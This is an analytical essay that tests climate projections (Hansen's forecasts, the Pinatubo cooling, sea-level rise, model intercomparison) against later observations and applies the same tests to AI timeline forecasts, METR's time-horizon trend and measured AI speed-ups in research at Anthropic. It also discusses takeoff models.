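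A more technical doubt is that scientists also have to estimate the forcing, and industrial haze is the largest source of uncertainty in those estimates. Hansen and Kharecha (2025), in *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, argue that the cooling effect of haze grew between 1970 and 2005, contrary to the IPCC's best estimate, and that climate sensitivity is substantially higher than 3 °C. If they are right, the true forcing rose more slowly than the test assumes, and some of the models that passed are not sensitive enough. Hausfather and colleagues allowed for uncertainty by comparing each projection with 5,000 combinations of temperature records and forcing estimates, which makes the test fairer but also easier to pass.

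### Forecasts that nobody could tune

All 17 projections covered years that were still in the future when they were made. Most comparisons of models with data are hindcasts, which are weaker evidence if the modellers tuned the model to the same record. The success of the early 1970s projections is more impressive because there was no clear warming to tune to at the time.

The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines in June 1991 provided a quicker test. It put enough haze into the stratosphere to shade the whole planet, and Hansen's group ran its 1988 model with an estimate of that haze. *Potential climate impact of Mount Pinatubo eruption* (Hansen, Lacis and colleagues, 1992) forecast that the cooling would begin late in 1991, peak late in 1992 and give way to record warmth later in the decade. In December 1991, before anyone had measured any cooling, Hansen said publicly that the models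 were wrong if substantial cooling didn't come within two years (Los Angeles Times, *Volcano's Fallout Tests Theories on Atmosphere* (1991)).

The model had forecast that the Pinatubo eruption would cool the globe by about half a degree, and *Pinatubo global cooling on target*, a report in *Science*, found that temperatures for 1992 agreed. Record warmth returned by 1998, as expected. *A Pinatubo Climate Modeling Investigation* (Hansen, Sato, Ruedy and colleagues, 1996) reported that the model had made the surface somewhat too cold and kept the stratosphere warm for too short a time.

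The Pinatubo forecast was public and specific, and it could have failed within two years. Its success is good evidence that the model handled sunlight and heat correctly, but weak evidence about climate sensitivity, the warming from doubled carbon dioxide, which policymakers also need to know. A volcano's haze lasts a couple of years, and Sato and colleagues point out that the planet's response over such a short time depends only weakly on climate sensitivity.

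Stratospheric cooling helps identify the cause of the warming. Carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere but cools the stratosphere, where it mostly sends heat out to space. A brighter sun would warm both. Early climate models produced warming below and cooling above, and satellites and weather balloons have since confirmed this pattern (Simpson, Shaw and colleagues, 2025, *Confronting Earth System Model trends with observations*). Ozone loss also cooled the lower stratosphere, so the upper stratosphere gives a clearer test of carbon dioxide's effect.

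When models and measurements disagree, the measurements may be wrong. Early satellite records of the lower atmosphere showed much less warming than surface records did, and much of that difference disappeared as researchers corrected the satellite data. A gap remains in the tropics, where most simulations still warm more than the satellite records show, and a recent revision of one of those records widened it.

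Researchers have also used conditions from the last ice age to study climate sensitivity since at least 1984, when Hansen, Lacis and colleagues published *Climate Sensitivity*. But comparisons with past climates are hindcasts, because modellers already know roughly what happened.

### Where the models fail

Simpson and colleagues reviewed how well recent climate models reproduce 27 trends. They counted ten successes, including global temperature, global humidity and the rise in marine heatwaves. They counted another seven as partial successes, where the models usually got the direction right but the size wrong. The models and observations disagreed in six cases, and the evidence was too uncertain in the other four.

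Models and observations disagree most seriously in the tropical Pacific. Most models simulate more warming in the east than in the west, but the east has cooled relative to the west. Of 495 simulations, only one had a trend as strong as the observed average, and only 20 reached the low end of the observed range. The Pacific affects weather over much of the world, so errors there may cause errors elsewhere.

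The models also simulate warming and shrinking sea ice in the Southern Ocean since 1979. The real ocean cooled slightly, and its ice expanded until it declined suddenly in recent years. In dry regions, the models make the air near the ground moister at nearly the rate thermodynamics allows, but on average it hasn't become moister. Projections that are too humid could mislead people planning for drought or fire. Extreme summer heat has risen faster in western and central Europe than in most models, so a health ministry relying on those models could underprepare for heatwaves there.

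Some apparent successes are doubtful. In an earlier generation of models, only the runs that warmed the planet too much reproduced the observed loss of Arctic sea ice. But Simpson and colleagues warn that a mismatch is easier to publish than a match, and that researchers who check enough regions and periods will find some mismatches by chance.

The heat of 2023 and 2024 raised the opposite worry, that the models warm too slowly. Hausfather's *Comparing climate models with observations* (Skeptical Science, December 2025) compares three generations of models with data up to that year. The planet had warmed by about 0.4 °C per decade over the previous 15 years. The models from around 2004 match the trend since 1970 almost exactly, but almost all of them simulated slower warming since the early 2000s than was observed. On average, the newest models have warmed about a quarter too fast since 1970,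 but they come close to the recent rate.

Projections match observations better when scientists leave out the newest models that respond too strongly to carbon dioxide. But they chose which models to leave out after seeing much of the observational record, so the better match is weaker evidence than a forecast would be.

Hausfather thinks it is too early to say which models are right. The 15 years began with a cool La Niña and ended soon after a warm El Niño, which would steepen the trend. He also recalls the supposed pause in warming between 1998 and 2012, which largely vanished once researchers corrected the ocean measurements and natural swings reversed. But the gap between observations and the 2011 generation of models is larger now than it was then. Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf have since removed the estimated effects of El Niño and other short-term influences and still find that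 warming has sped up. RealClimate considers their methods generally sound. According to ScienceBlog, 2023 and 2024 remain the two warmest years even without El Niño, but Foster and Rahmstorf don't explain the acceleration. Forster and colleagues estimate in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026) that human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37 °C in 2025 and will push it past 1.5 °C in about four years.

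In 1996 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and it rose 9 (Tulane University, *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*). The projection was close partly because errors in its components offset each other. It underestimated the water from melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so it must have overestimated the other sources by about one. Scientists in the 1990s knew little about how warm seawater can destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and Greenland's ice has also flowed into the ocean faster than they expected.

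This error matters more for the future than for the past, because the ice sheets could dominate sea level rise and the other errors may no longer compensate. In the last warm period between ice ages, over 115,000 years ago, the planet was only 0.5 to 1.5 °C warmer than in preindustrial times, yet the sea was probably several metres higher, according to *Already Too Warm for the Ice Sheets* (2025). Sea level assessments therefore use experts' judgements about the ice as well as models.

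### What made these tests possible

The early modellers published their temperature curves with the assumptions behind them. Hausfather and colleagues could therefore recover the numbers, though they had to trace some from printed figures. Even now, RealClimate can compare models with observations only where somebody has archived the output publicly, and it finds that many archives are closed or hard to locate.

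The projections were also for a quantity that people were already measuring, the global average temperature. Several groups calculate it, so no modeller could redefine it after seeing the result.

Weather forecasters learn every day whether yesterday's forecast was right, and forecasts have improved quickly as a result. Climate projections take decades to test because the trend must stand out from natural swings, and ten years was too short to test the IPCC's 2007 projection. The Pinatubo eruption was an exception because it produced a large, sudden forcing.

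Finally, the modellers had kept their emissions assumptions separate from their climate calculations. If Hansen had published only a temperature curve, nobody could have worked out how much of his excess warming came from the model and how much from methane that people never emitted.

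## Check AI timeline forecasts against later events

Most early AI forecasters published less than Hansen did, giving a year for human-level AI but little that anyone could check before then. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 such forecasts, the oldest from around 1950. The predicted dates clustered 15 to 25 years after the forecast, and experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. Every date that has passed was wrong, and nobody can check the rest yet. Sarma and colleagues, citing later work by Armstrong and Sotala, describe AI forecasting methods as young, with limited track records.

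An evaluator can check a forecast much sooner if the forecaster published its inputs, such as the growth of computing power, and some intermediate results, such as expected benchmark scores. A few forecasters have failed such checks and learned from them. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Lifland admitted in July 2022 that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated" AI's progress on two standard benchmarks, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge. He then moved his median forecast for AGI from 2060 to 2050.

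### Dates from the speed of the brain

Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI had an input that others could check. He estimated that the brain performs about ten trillion calculations a second, and he expected supercomputers to match it by 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed well before then, but nobody got human-level intelligence out of them, because fast hardware turned out not to be enough.

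Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, each forecast human-level AI for the late 2020s. Those dates haven't arrived, and Moravec's two dates, 2010 and 2040, are thirty years apart. The AI Futures Project thinks all three forecasters have held up surprisingly well compared with what most people would have said at the time, and it is partly right, since many experts then thought the question absurd. But their forecasts look good mainly because today's forecasters agree with them, and partly because people remember the old forecasts that now look sensible and forget the others.

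### What Cotra got right and wrong

Cotra published her inputs, so Biological Anchors can fail in more informative ways. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander's retrospective, draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the inputs of Davidson's model with Epoch AI's later figures. Most of the comparison applies to Cotra's model too:

| Growth per year | What Cotra and Davidson expected | Epoch AI's later figure |
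|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training run | about 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3 times | 3.0 times |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6 times | 10.7 times |

The forecasts were close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, so they roughly predicted the boom in data centres. They left out the growing length of training runs. Algorithmic progress accounts for about three-quarters of the total error on a logarithmic scale. Five years of growth at the forecast rate of 3.6 times a year multiplies effective compute by about 600, while five years at Epoch AI's rate of 10.7 multiplies it by about 140,000. Epoch AI's rate is only partly an observation, because it also includes companies' plans for the next few years.

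With Davidson's own 2023 settings, his model gave 2040 as the date for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project, while Alexander gives the median as 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into the model, the date moved to 2030, at least ten years earlier on either figure. Correcting the inputs in this way resembles the test of Hansen's projection, which separated wrong assumptions about emissions from the model's response to emissions. Evaluators could compare Hansen's corrected result with measured warming, but the corrected date of 2030 can so far only be compared with other people's forecasts.

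Alexander judges Cotra's model generously, crediting her with betting that AI would improve smoothly as computation grew. He thinks correcting just one parameter would have brought her forecast very close to today's. But he admits that the model assigned less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, so its range was both too late and too narrow.

One critic replied that a forecast should be judged by whether it was right, and that Yudkowsky did better. Yudkowsky had argued that people would either succeed with current methods sooner than Cotra expected or find new ones, so 2050 was too late. Alexander accepts that this reasoning was basically sound, although no new method has replaced deep learning. Yudkowsky's forecast was also less specific. He argued that the date would be sooner than 2050, a claim that could fail in fewer ways than a full set of probabilities by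 year.

The critic's second complaint is about averaging. Cotra's evolution anchor depends almost entirely on the nervous systems of nematodes, and Alexander defends it by noting that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. The critic compares this to an economist who puts a 10% chance on the Second Coming and another 10% on help from aliens. The two might cancel, but a finance minister would still have reason to doubt the rest of the forecast. The complaint seems right about method, but it matters less in practice than it sounds, because the medium-horizon anchor alone gives 2050 at Cotra's growth rates, almost the same as her overall median.

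Even if human-level AI arrived in 2031, evaluators would have trouble telling whether the medium-horizon anchor or another one was right. If affordable computation grows 10.7-fold a year, the long-horizon anchor becomes affordable only five years after the short-horizon anchor, although it requires 100,000 times as much computation.

They also disagree about 2024, when companies began to get better answers by letting AI systems compute for longer before replying. The critic thinks this is the kind of unforeseen change Yudkowsky had in mind. GPT-5 probably took no more than about ten times the training computation of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter across twelve powers of ten. Another participant agreed with him, arguing that longer computation soon costs more than hiring a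 person. Cotra's model has a gap whichever of them is right about its size, because it didn't include computation at the time of use.

### An out-of-sample test of METR's trend

METR's time-horizon trend allows a cleaner test, because METR published it in March 2025 and went on measuring new AI systems. The best system then was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released on 24 February 2025, with a 50% horizon of about 60 minutes. The long-run doubling time was about 207 days. A forecaster could have written down this formula at the time:

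*predicted horizon = 60 minutes × 2^(days since release ÷ 207)*

The table compares this formula with METR's estimates for two of the systems that Anthropic released over the following year:

| System | Days later | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate | Doubling time that would have fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November 2025) | 273 | 2.5 hours | nearly 5 hours | about 120 days |
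| Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 346 | 3.2 hours | about 12 hours | about 97 days |

The trend correctly predicted that the horizon would grow, but by February 2026 the estimated horizon was nearly four times as long as predicted. If it had doubled every 207 days, it would have reached 12 hours in March 2027, about 13 months later than it did.

Measurement error could explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. METR has few tasks that take people many hours, so a handful of successes can move an estimate a long way, and the miss for Opus 4.5 could be partly luck. The top of METR's range for systems that can do such tasks is several times the central figure. METR also changed its set of tasks in January 2026, and Kokotajlo and colleagues report that the trend is faster on the new set. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered recent results by up to a fifth. If the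 12-hour result fell by another fifth, it would still be three times the prediction.

This test can't run much longer with the same tasks. METR calls time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and a system with a 12-hour horizon is less than one doubling from that limit. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading AI benchmarks often become too easy within two years of release. Climate scientists have also had to correct their temperature records, but they can keep using thermometers as the planet warms.

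A forecast using only the data since 2024 would have been more accurate, because horizons had already begun to grow faster. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought this faster growth was more likely than not to slow within a year or two, but the next results stayed on the faster trend.

Kokotajlo had also said in advance that he would expect AI milestones sooner if benchmark trends kept their pace or AI revenue grew at least fourfold in 2026, and later if revenue doubled or less. By April the horizon trend had kept its pace and Anthropic's revenue was still growing about tenfold a year, so he moved his dates earlier. This resembles Hansen's public statement about Pinatubo, except that Hansen named a result that would have shown his models were wrong, while Kokotajlo named results that would change his estimate.

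The success of the faster trend doesn't show whether METR's tasks resemble the work that matters. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that they don't. He says testers need tasks that a program can mark as a success or a failure, which leaves out much of the mess of real research. He cites internal OpenAI data on the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extensions of METR's chart implied. He thinks the gap between the charts and real work is widening.

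Naam's objection is serious, even though four months is a short record and he uses little data from Anthropic, which he says hasn't published comparable figures. METR's trend can hold for METR's tasks without holding for research, and the forecast of an Automated Coder depends on research and engineering as companies do them. An official who cites the trend should therefore also ask for measurements from inside several companies.

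### How the forecasters' dates moved

The AI Futures Project has published its past forecasts, so its record is easier to check than most forecasters'. The table gives the median dates from its two longest-serving forecasters, after their own adjustments to the models. It lists the milestones separately because the dates for an Automated Coder (AC) and for an AI that matches top experts at virtually everything (TED-AI) can differ by several years.

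| Milestone | When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | April 2025 | – | 2030 |
| Automated Coder | December 2025 | 2030 | mid-2032 |
| | January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| | April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| | August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | December 2025 | 2031 | – |
| | August 2026 | end of 2028 | – |
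| | November 2026 | during 2027 | during 2027 |
| TED-AI | April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| | July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| | November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| | January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| | April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. The team's forecast dates moved later for most of 2025 and earlier for most of 2026. A small part of the 2026 movement may come from the team's decision in August to leave any deliberate slowdown out of its dates.

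In 2025, the forecast dates moved later mostly because the team rebuilt its model. The two versions behind *AI 2027* had median dates of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and the December 2025 model, with Lifland's settings, had 2032. With every input at its median, the date moved by about five years. The team attributes roughly two of them to a smaller boost from AI before coding is fully automated. About one more year came from slower expected growth in computing power and staff, and about another from counting the computing power that experiments need. The remaining year came from changes to other parameters, mostly the ones that govern time horizons. Only about seven months of that came from the 80% horizon having grown more slowly than expected.

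The forecasters pushed their date back in December 2025 mainly because they had changed their model, though an official who read the news might have thought that AI progress had disappointed them. Evidence over the next eleven months then moved the dates earlier. In April the forecasters cited METR's new measurements and the usefulness of coding tools. In November the main cause was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, largely because of AI. That estimate casts some doubt on the largest of the December changes, which had reduced the model's estimate of how much AI would help at this stage. The team was right to fix its bug and to allow for software progress getting harder, but these changes may have removed errors that were cancelling others.

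Newspapers made the shift in forecasts look larger than it was. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian and others compared the year *AI 2027* treated as most likely with a later median, and mistook Lifland's settings, the default on the project's website, for Kokotajlo's view. The forecasters had contributed to the first mistake. Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) explains that Kokotajlo's median slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working. They left the story in 2027 because that was still the single most likely year and moving it would have been annoying. Other team members had later medians, so Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

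The forecasts moved much more over longer periods. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2038 at the start of 2024 and 2031 in April 2025. Kokotajlo's was about 2070 in 2018, which the project inferred from his 30% chance for 2040, and it had reached 2027 by the end of 2022. He kept it there for two years and only began to move it later in February 2025. Lifland learned a great deal in the four years his median moved from 2060 to 2031, but his earlier stated uncertainty was probably also too small.

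Others disagree about whether the latest revision goes too far. thezvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks many people who changed their dates in November were catching up with evidence they should have accepted months earlier. He adds that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date dramatically.

### Waiting for the milestone

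No forecaster's date for an Automated Coder has yet met its test, and a single missed date would settle less than people might expect. Take the forecasts that Lifland and colleagues published in August 2026, and suppose that November 2027 ends without an Automated Coder. Kokotajlo had given that outcome a 50% chance. Lifland had put 10% on an arrival by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030, so he must have given the outcome somewhere around 85%. The evidence then favours Lifland by:

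*0.85 ÷ 0.50 = 1.7 to 1*

The arrival date of an Automated Coder is a weak test of Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts. If there is still none in April 2030, that would favor Lifland by nearly 5 to 1, because he gave that outcome just under 50% and Kokotajlo gave it 10%. An arrival in 2027 would be stronger evidence for Kokotajlo. Either way there will be only one result, whereas Hausfather and colleagues had 17 projections and decades of temperatures to check them against.

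There may not be even one result to check, because the dates assume no deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies hold AI back, later events will not show whether the forecasts were right. Evaluators could still test Hansen's projection after he guessed emissions wrong, because they could divide the warming by the forcing, which scientists estimate without using the temperature record. For AI, they would divide the gain in ability by the gain in effective compute. But as the AI Futures Project acknowledges, effective compute cannot be defined without a measure of ability. To say that better algorithms have doubled effective compute, researchers first have to judge that a system is as able as one trained with twice the computation. They can count chips and spending without this judgement, but on Epoch AI's figures algorithms supply nearly half of the growth in effective compute.

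## Check takeoff models against measured speed-ups in AI research

Evaluators can test a takeoff model before an Automated Coder exists, because the model also depends on how much AI already speeds up AI research, which they can measure now. The published figures are easy to confuse because they measure different things. Coding uplift covers only writing software. Researcher uplift is how much more research one person gets done, and it is usually smaller than coding uplift because researchers also think, write and wait for experiments. Takeoff models mainly forecast the pace of progress, which is how quickly a company's AI systems improve and depends on its chips as well as its people.

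### Timing developers with and without AI

The best-controlled evidence is about coding. In early 2025 METR asked experienced developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own open-source projects, then randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own speed-up.

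METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, and published the results in February 2026 (METR 2026). Ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new ones took 4% less. These correspond to the coding uplifts of about 1.2 and 1.04 that Kokotajlo weighed, but both confidence intervals include no effect.

METR thinks these results are unreliable and probably too low, partly because keen users of AI stayed away. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they had left some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put some people off.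 The more useful AI becomes, the harder it is to recruit people who will work without it, so this kind of trial becomes less reliable as the speed-up grows.

### Anthropic's surveys and code

Companies have data on more capable systems, but nobody has run a controlled trial of those systems. In its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported that heavy users estimated a median uplift of 2 and a mean above 3. A post by wunan on the forum LessWrong highlighted these figures and a researcher's suspicion that they were inflated. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a later Anthropic survey and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

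Code records don't depend on anyone's memory. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out by how much (Kwa (2026)). If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1, then:

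*researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8*

The estimate is about the same whether the elasticity is 0.5 or 2. But AI-written code may take more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, and correcting for this lowers the uplift to about 2. People also use AI to write code they would never have bothered to write by hand, so some of it adds little to research. Kwa settled on about 2.5 and noted that others at METR disagreed.

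To get from researchers to the pace of progress, Kwa used a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

*pace = researcher uplift^0.55 × growth in computing power^0.45*

With the same chips, an uplift of 2.5 multiplies the pace by about 1.65, and doubling the pace takes an uplift of 3.5. Kwa's estimate is therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that it was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its pace because of AI.

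Progress can also speed up because of a new kind of model, whether or not AI did the research behind it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of ability and compared how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, mainly because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written before METR's autumn report, Todd judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

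In August, Anthropic's public risk report described its research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026)). But according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

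In September Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster. Anthropic has met this limit, with human code review becoming the bottleneck as Claude writes more of the code (The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*).

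### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

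The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

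The result depends partly on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a speed-up of 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). It also depends on choices in the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR suggests this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

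METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks that factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI helps mostly as an assistant and rarely works on its own.

In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated their own uplift at about 12x, double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR treats these polls as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up is not the same as the company's. Greenblatt's formula would convert a 12x uplift into a pace of 3.9x, about twice METR's estimate.

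METR also says its estimate could be too high or too low. It could be too high because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated AI's growing effect on the real world. Ramez Naam's slower trend for real research tasks at OpenAI supports the concern that METR's estimate is too high. Both estimates could be right if AI improves quickly on well-specified tasks and slowly on messier ones.

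Readers cannot settle this from the public report, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the roughly 100 pages METR wrote, including the detailed description of the data and the analysis of what might slow further progress. METR saw no sign that a shortage of chips, data or new ideas would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of these bottlenecks changed several times and it isn't confident. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence has more than one plausible interpretation, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

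Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give other companies a roadmap (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). That is a reasonable argument against publication, but it doesn't apply to sharing the evidence with a government that can keep it confidential. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

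thezvi was not surprised by the estimate and thinks METR should not have been either, since the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in September. Cotra, who now works at METR, read the report as evidence that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

### Comparing the estimate with AI 2027

Before METR's report, AI progress seemed slower than *AI 2027* had predicted. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, the measurable ones were coming true at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70 to 90%.

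In November, the same group concluded from METR's estimate that AI's contribution to the pace of AI development was five months ahead of the scenario (Lifland and colleagues). The two findings are compatible because the grading covered the results AI had achieved, while the November comparison covered how much AI was speeding up its own development.

Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone has raised the pace to 1.7 times the historical rate. The simplest version of this calculation is:

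*pace due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8*

Multiplying the causes instead of adding them gives 2^0.8, or about 1.7. The simple sum would give 1.24 if the overall speed-up were 1.3, and 2.6 if the speed-up were 3. A pace of 1.7 is a bigger change than it sounds, because reaching it requires a researcher uplift of 2.6 in Greenblatt's formula.

Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three, the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November 2026. He had published those settings in August, so this is an out-of-sample test, and the model did badly. If METR is right, the model underestimated how much AI would help at this stage. The team looked for the cause but could not reach a firm conclusion.

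It then forecast the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several other ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent trend in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
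| Trend in Anthropic's ratings of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Exponential trend in the uplift staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these methods leave out any further speed-up from automation, which would make the dates earlier. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, and the last uses the kind of self-reports that METR distrusts.

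The February date needs the most caution. The team kept the model that had failed and selected the rare runs that matched the new figure. A run can match for the wrong reason, as when climate runs reproduced the loss of Arctic sea ice only because they warmed the planet too much. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a pace of 1.2 in May 2026, the forecast moved later, because the runs that matched both figures had slower growth.

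### What a real test needs

A takeoff depends on whether *r*, the returns parameter in the growth equation, is above or below 1. METR's estimate does not show which, because a one-time rise in speed could occur in either case.

Suppose a company's software doubles every six months. AI then takes over the research, and the next doubling takes three months. The company buys no more chips, and the exponent *p* is 0.3, as before. The table gives the average pace in each of the following two years as a multiple of the old pace:

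| Returns parameter | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| *r* = 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| *r* = 1.2 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

All three figures for the first year are within the range METR considers plausible, from 1.3 to 3. The cases diverge only in the second year. If *r* is 0.4, progress becomes slower than before the jump, while at 1.2 it keeps accelerating. Even then, an evaluator has to distinguish 1.8 from 2.5, and METR's current confidence interval contains both.

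AI doesn't yet do all the research, and companies keep buying chips and hiring. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI. An evaluator has to subtract the effects of added chips and staff before attributing the remaining trend to AI. A benchmark index is also hard to use because *r* concerns doublings of software, and nobody knows how many index points correspond to a doubling.

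The evaluator also needs a reliable starting figure. If AI raised the pace to 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, its contribution (the amount above 1) grew 3.5-fold in six months, which would be a very fast takeoff. But Kwa's researcher uplift of 2.5 for the second quarter implies that the pace was already about 1.65. If that is right, AI's contribution has barely grown since. Both starting figures are estimates, and the choice between them changes the trend more than any likely error in the November figure.

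A government could reduce this uncertainty by asking METR to repeat its measurement every few months at Anthropic and other leading companies, using a method fixed in advance. In three of the five forecasts in the November table, a Superhuman AI Researcher could arrive before October 2027.

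## Compare models built by different teams

A measurement such as METR's tests one model at a time. Officials can also see whether models from different teams produce the same result. Climate scientists have done this since the late 1980s, and they have learned to check how much the teams borrow from each other.

### The same experiment for every climate model

If two modelling centres project different temperatures for 2100, the cause could be differences in their models' physics or in their assumptions about emissions. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which compares models that join an atmosphere to an ocean, rules out the second cause by having every centre run the same experiments with the same inputs. The centres also save their results in the same format. The first two rounds took place in 1996 and 1997, and the third was the first whose results any researcher could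 use. According to Gavin Schmidt's *CMIP5 simulations* (2011), the climate modellers proposed and specified the project themselves.

Some of the experiments are deliberately unrealistic. In one, carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year, so it doubles after about 70 years. The warming by then is the transient climate response. In another, modellers quadruple carbon dioxide overnight. The planet then absorbs more energy than it loses, and the gap shrinks as the planet warms. The gap would take many centuries to close, so researchers plot it against the warming so far and extend the line to where the gap is zero. Quadrupling is two doublings, so they halve the warming at that point to estimate the climate sensitivity. If the line reaches zero at 6.4 °C, the sensitivity is 3.2 °C.

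### Models with common ancestors

Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 climate models, 114 of which took part in CMIP. Modelling centres share components freely, and many start a new model by copying an existing one and renaming it. New Zealand's model, for example, shares much of its development with the British one, so someone who knew only their names would wrongly count them as two independent models.

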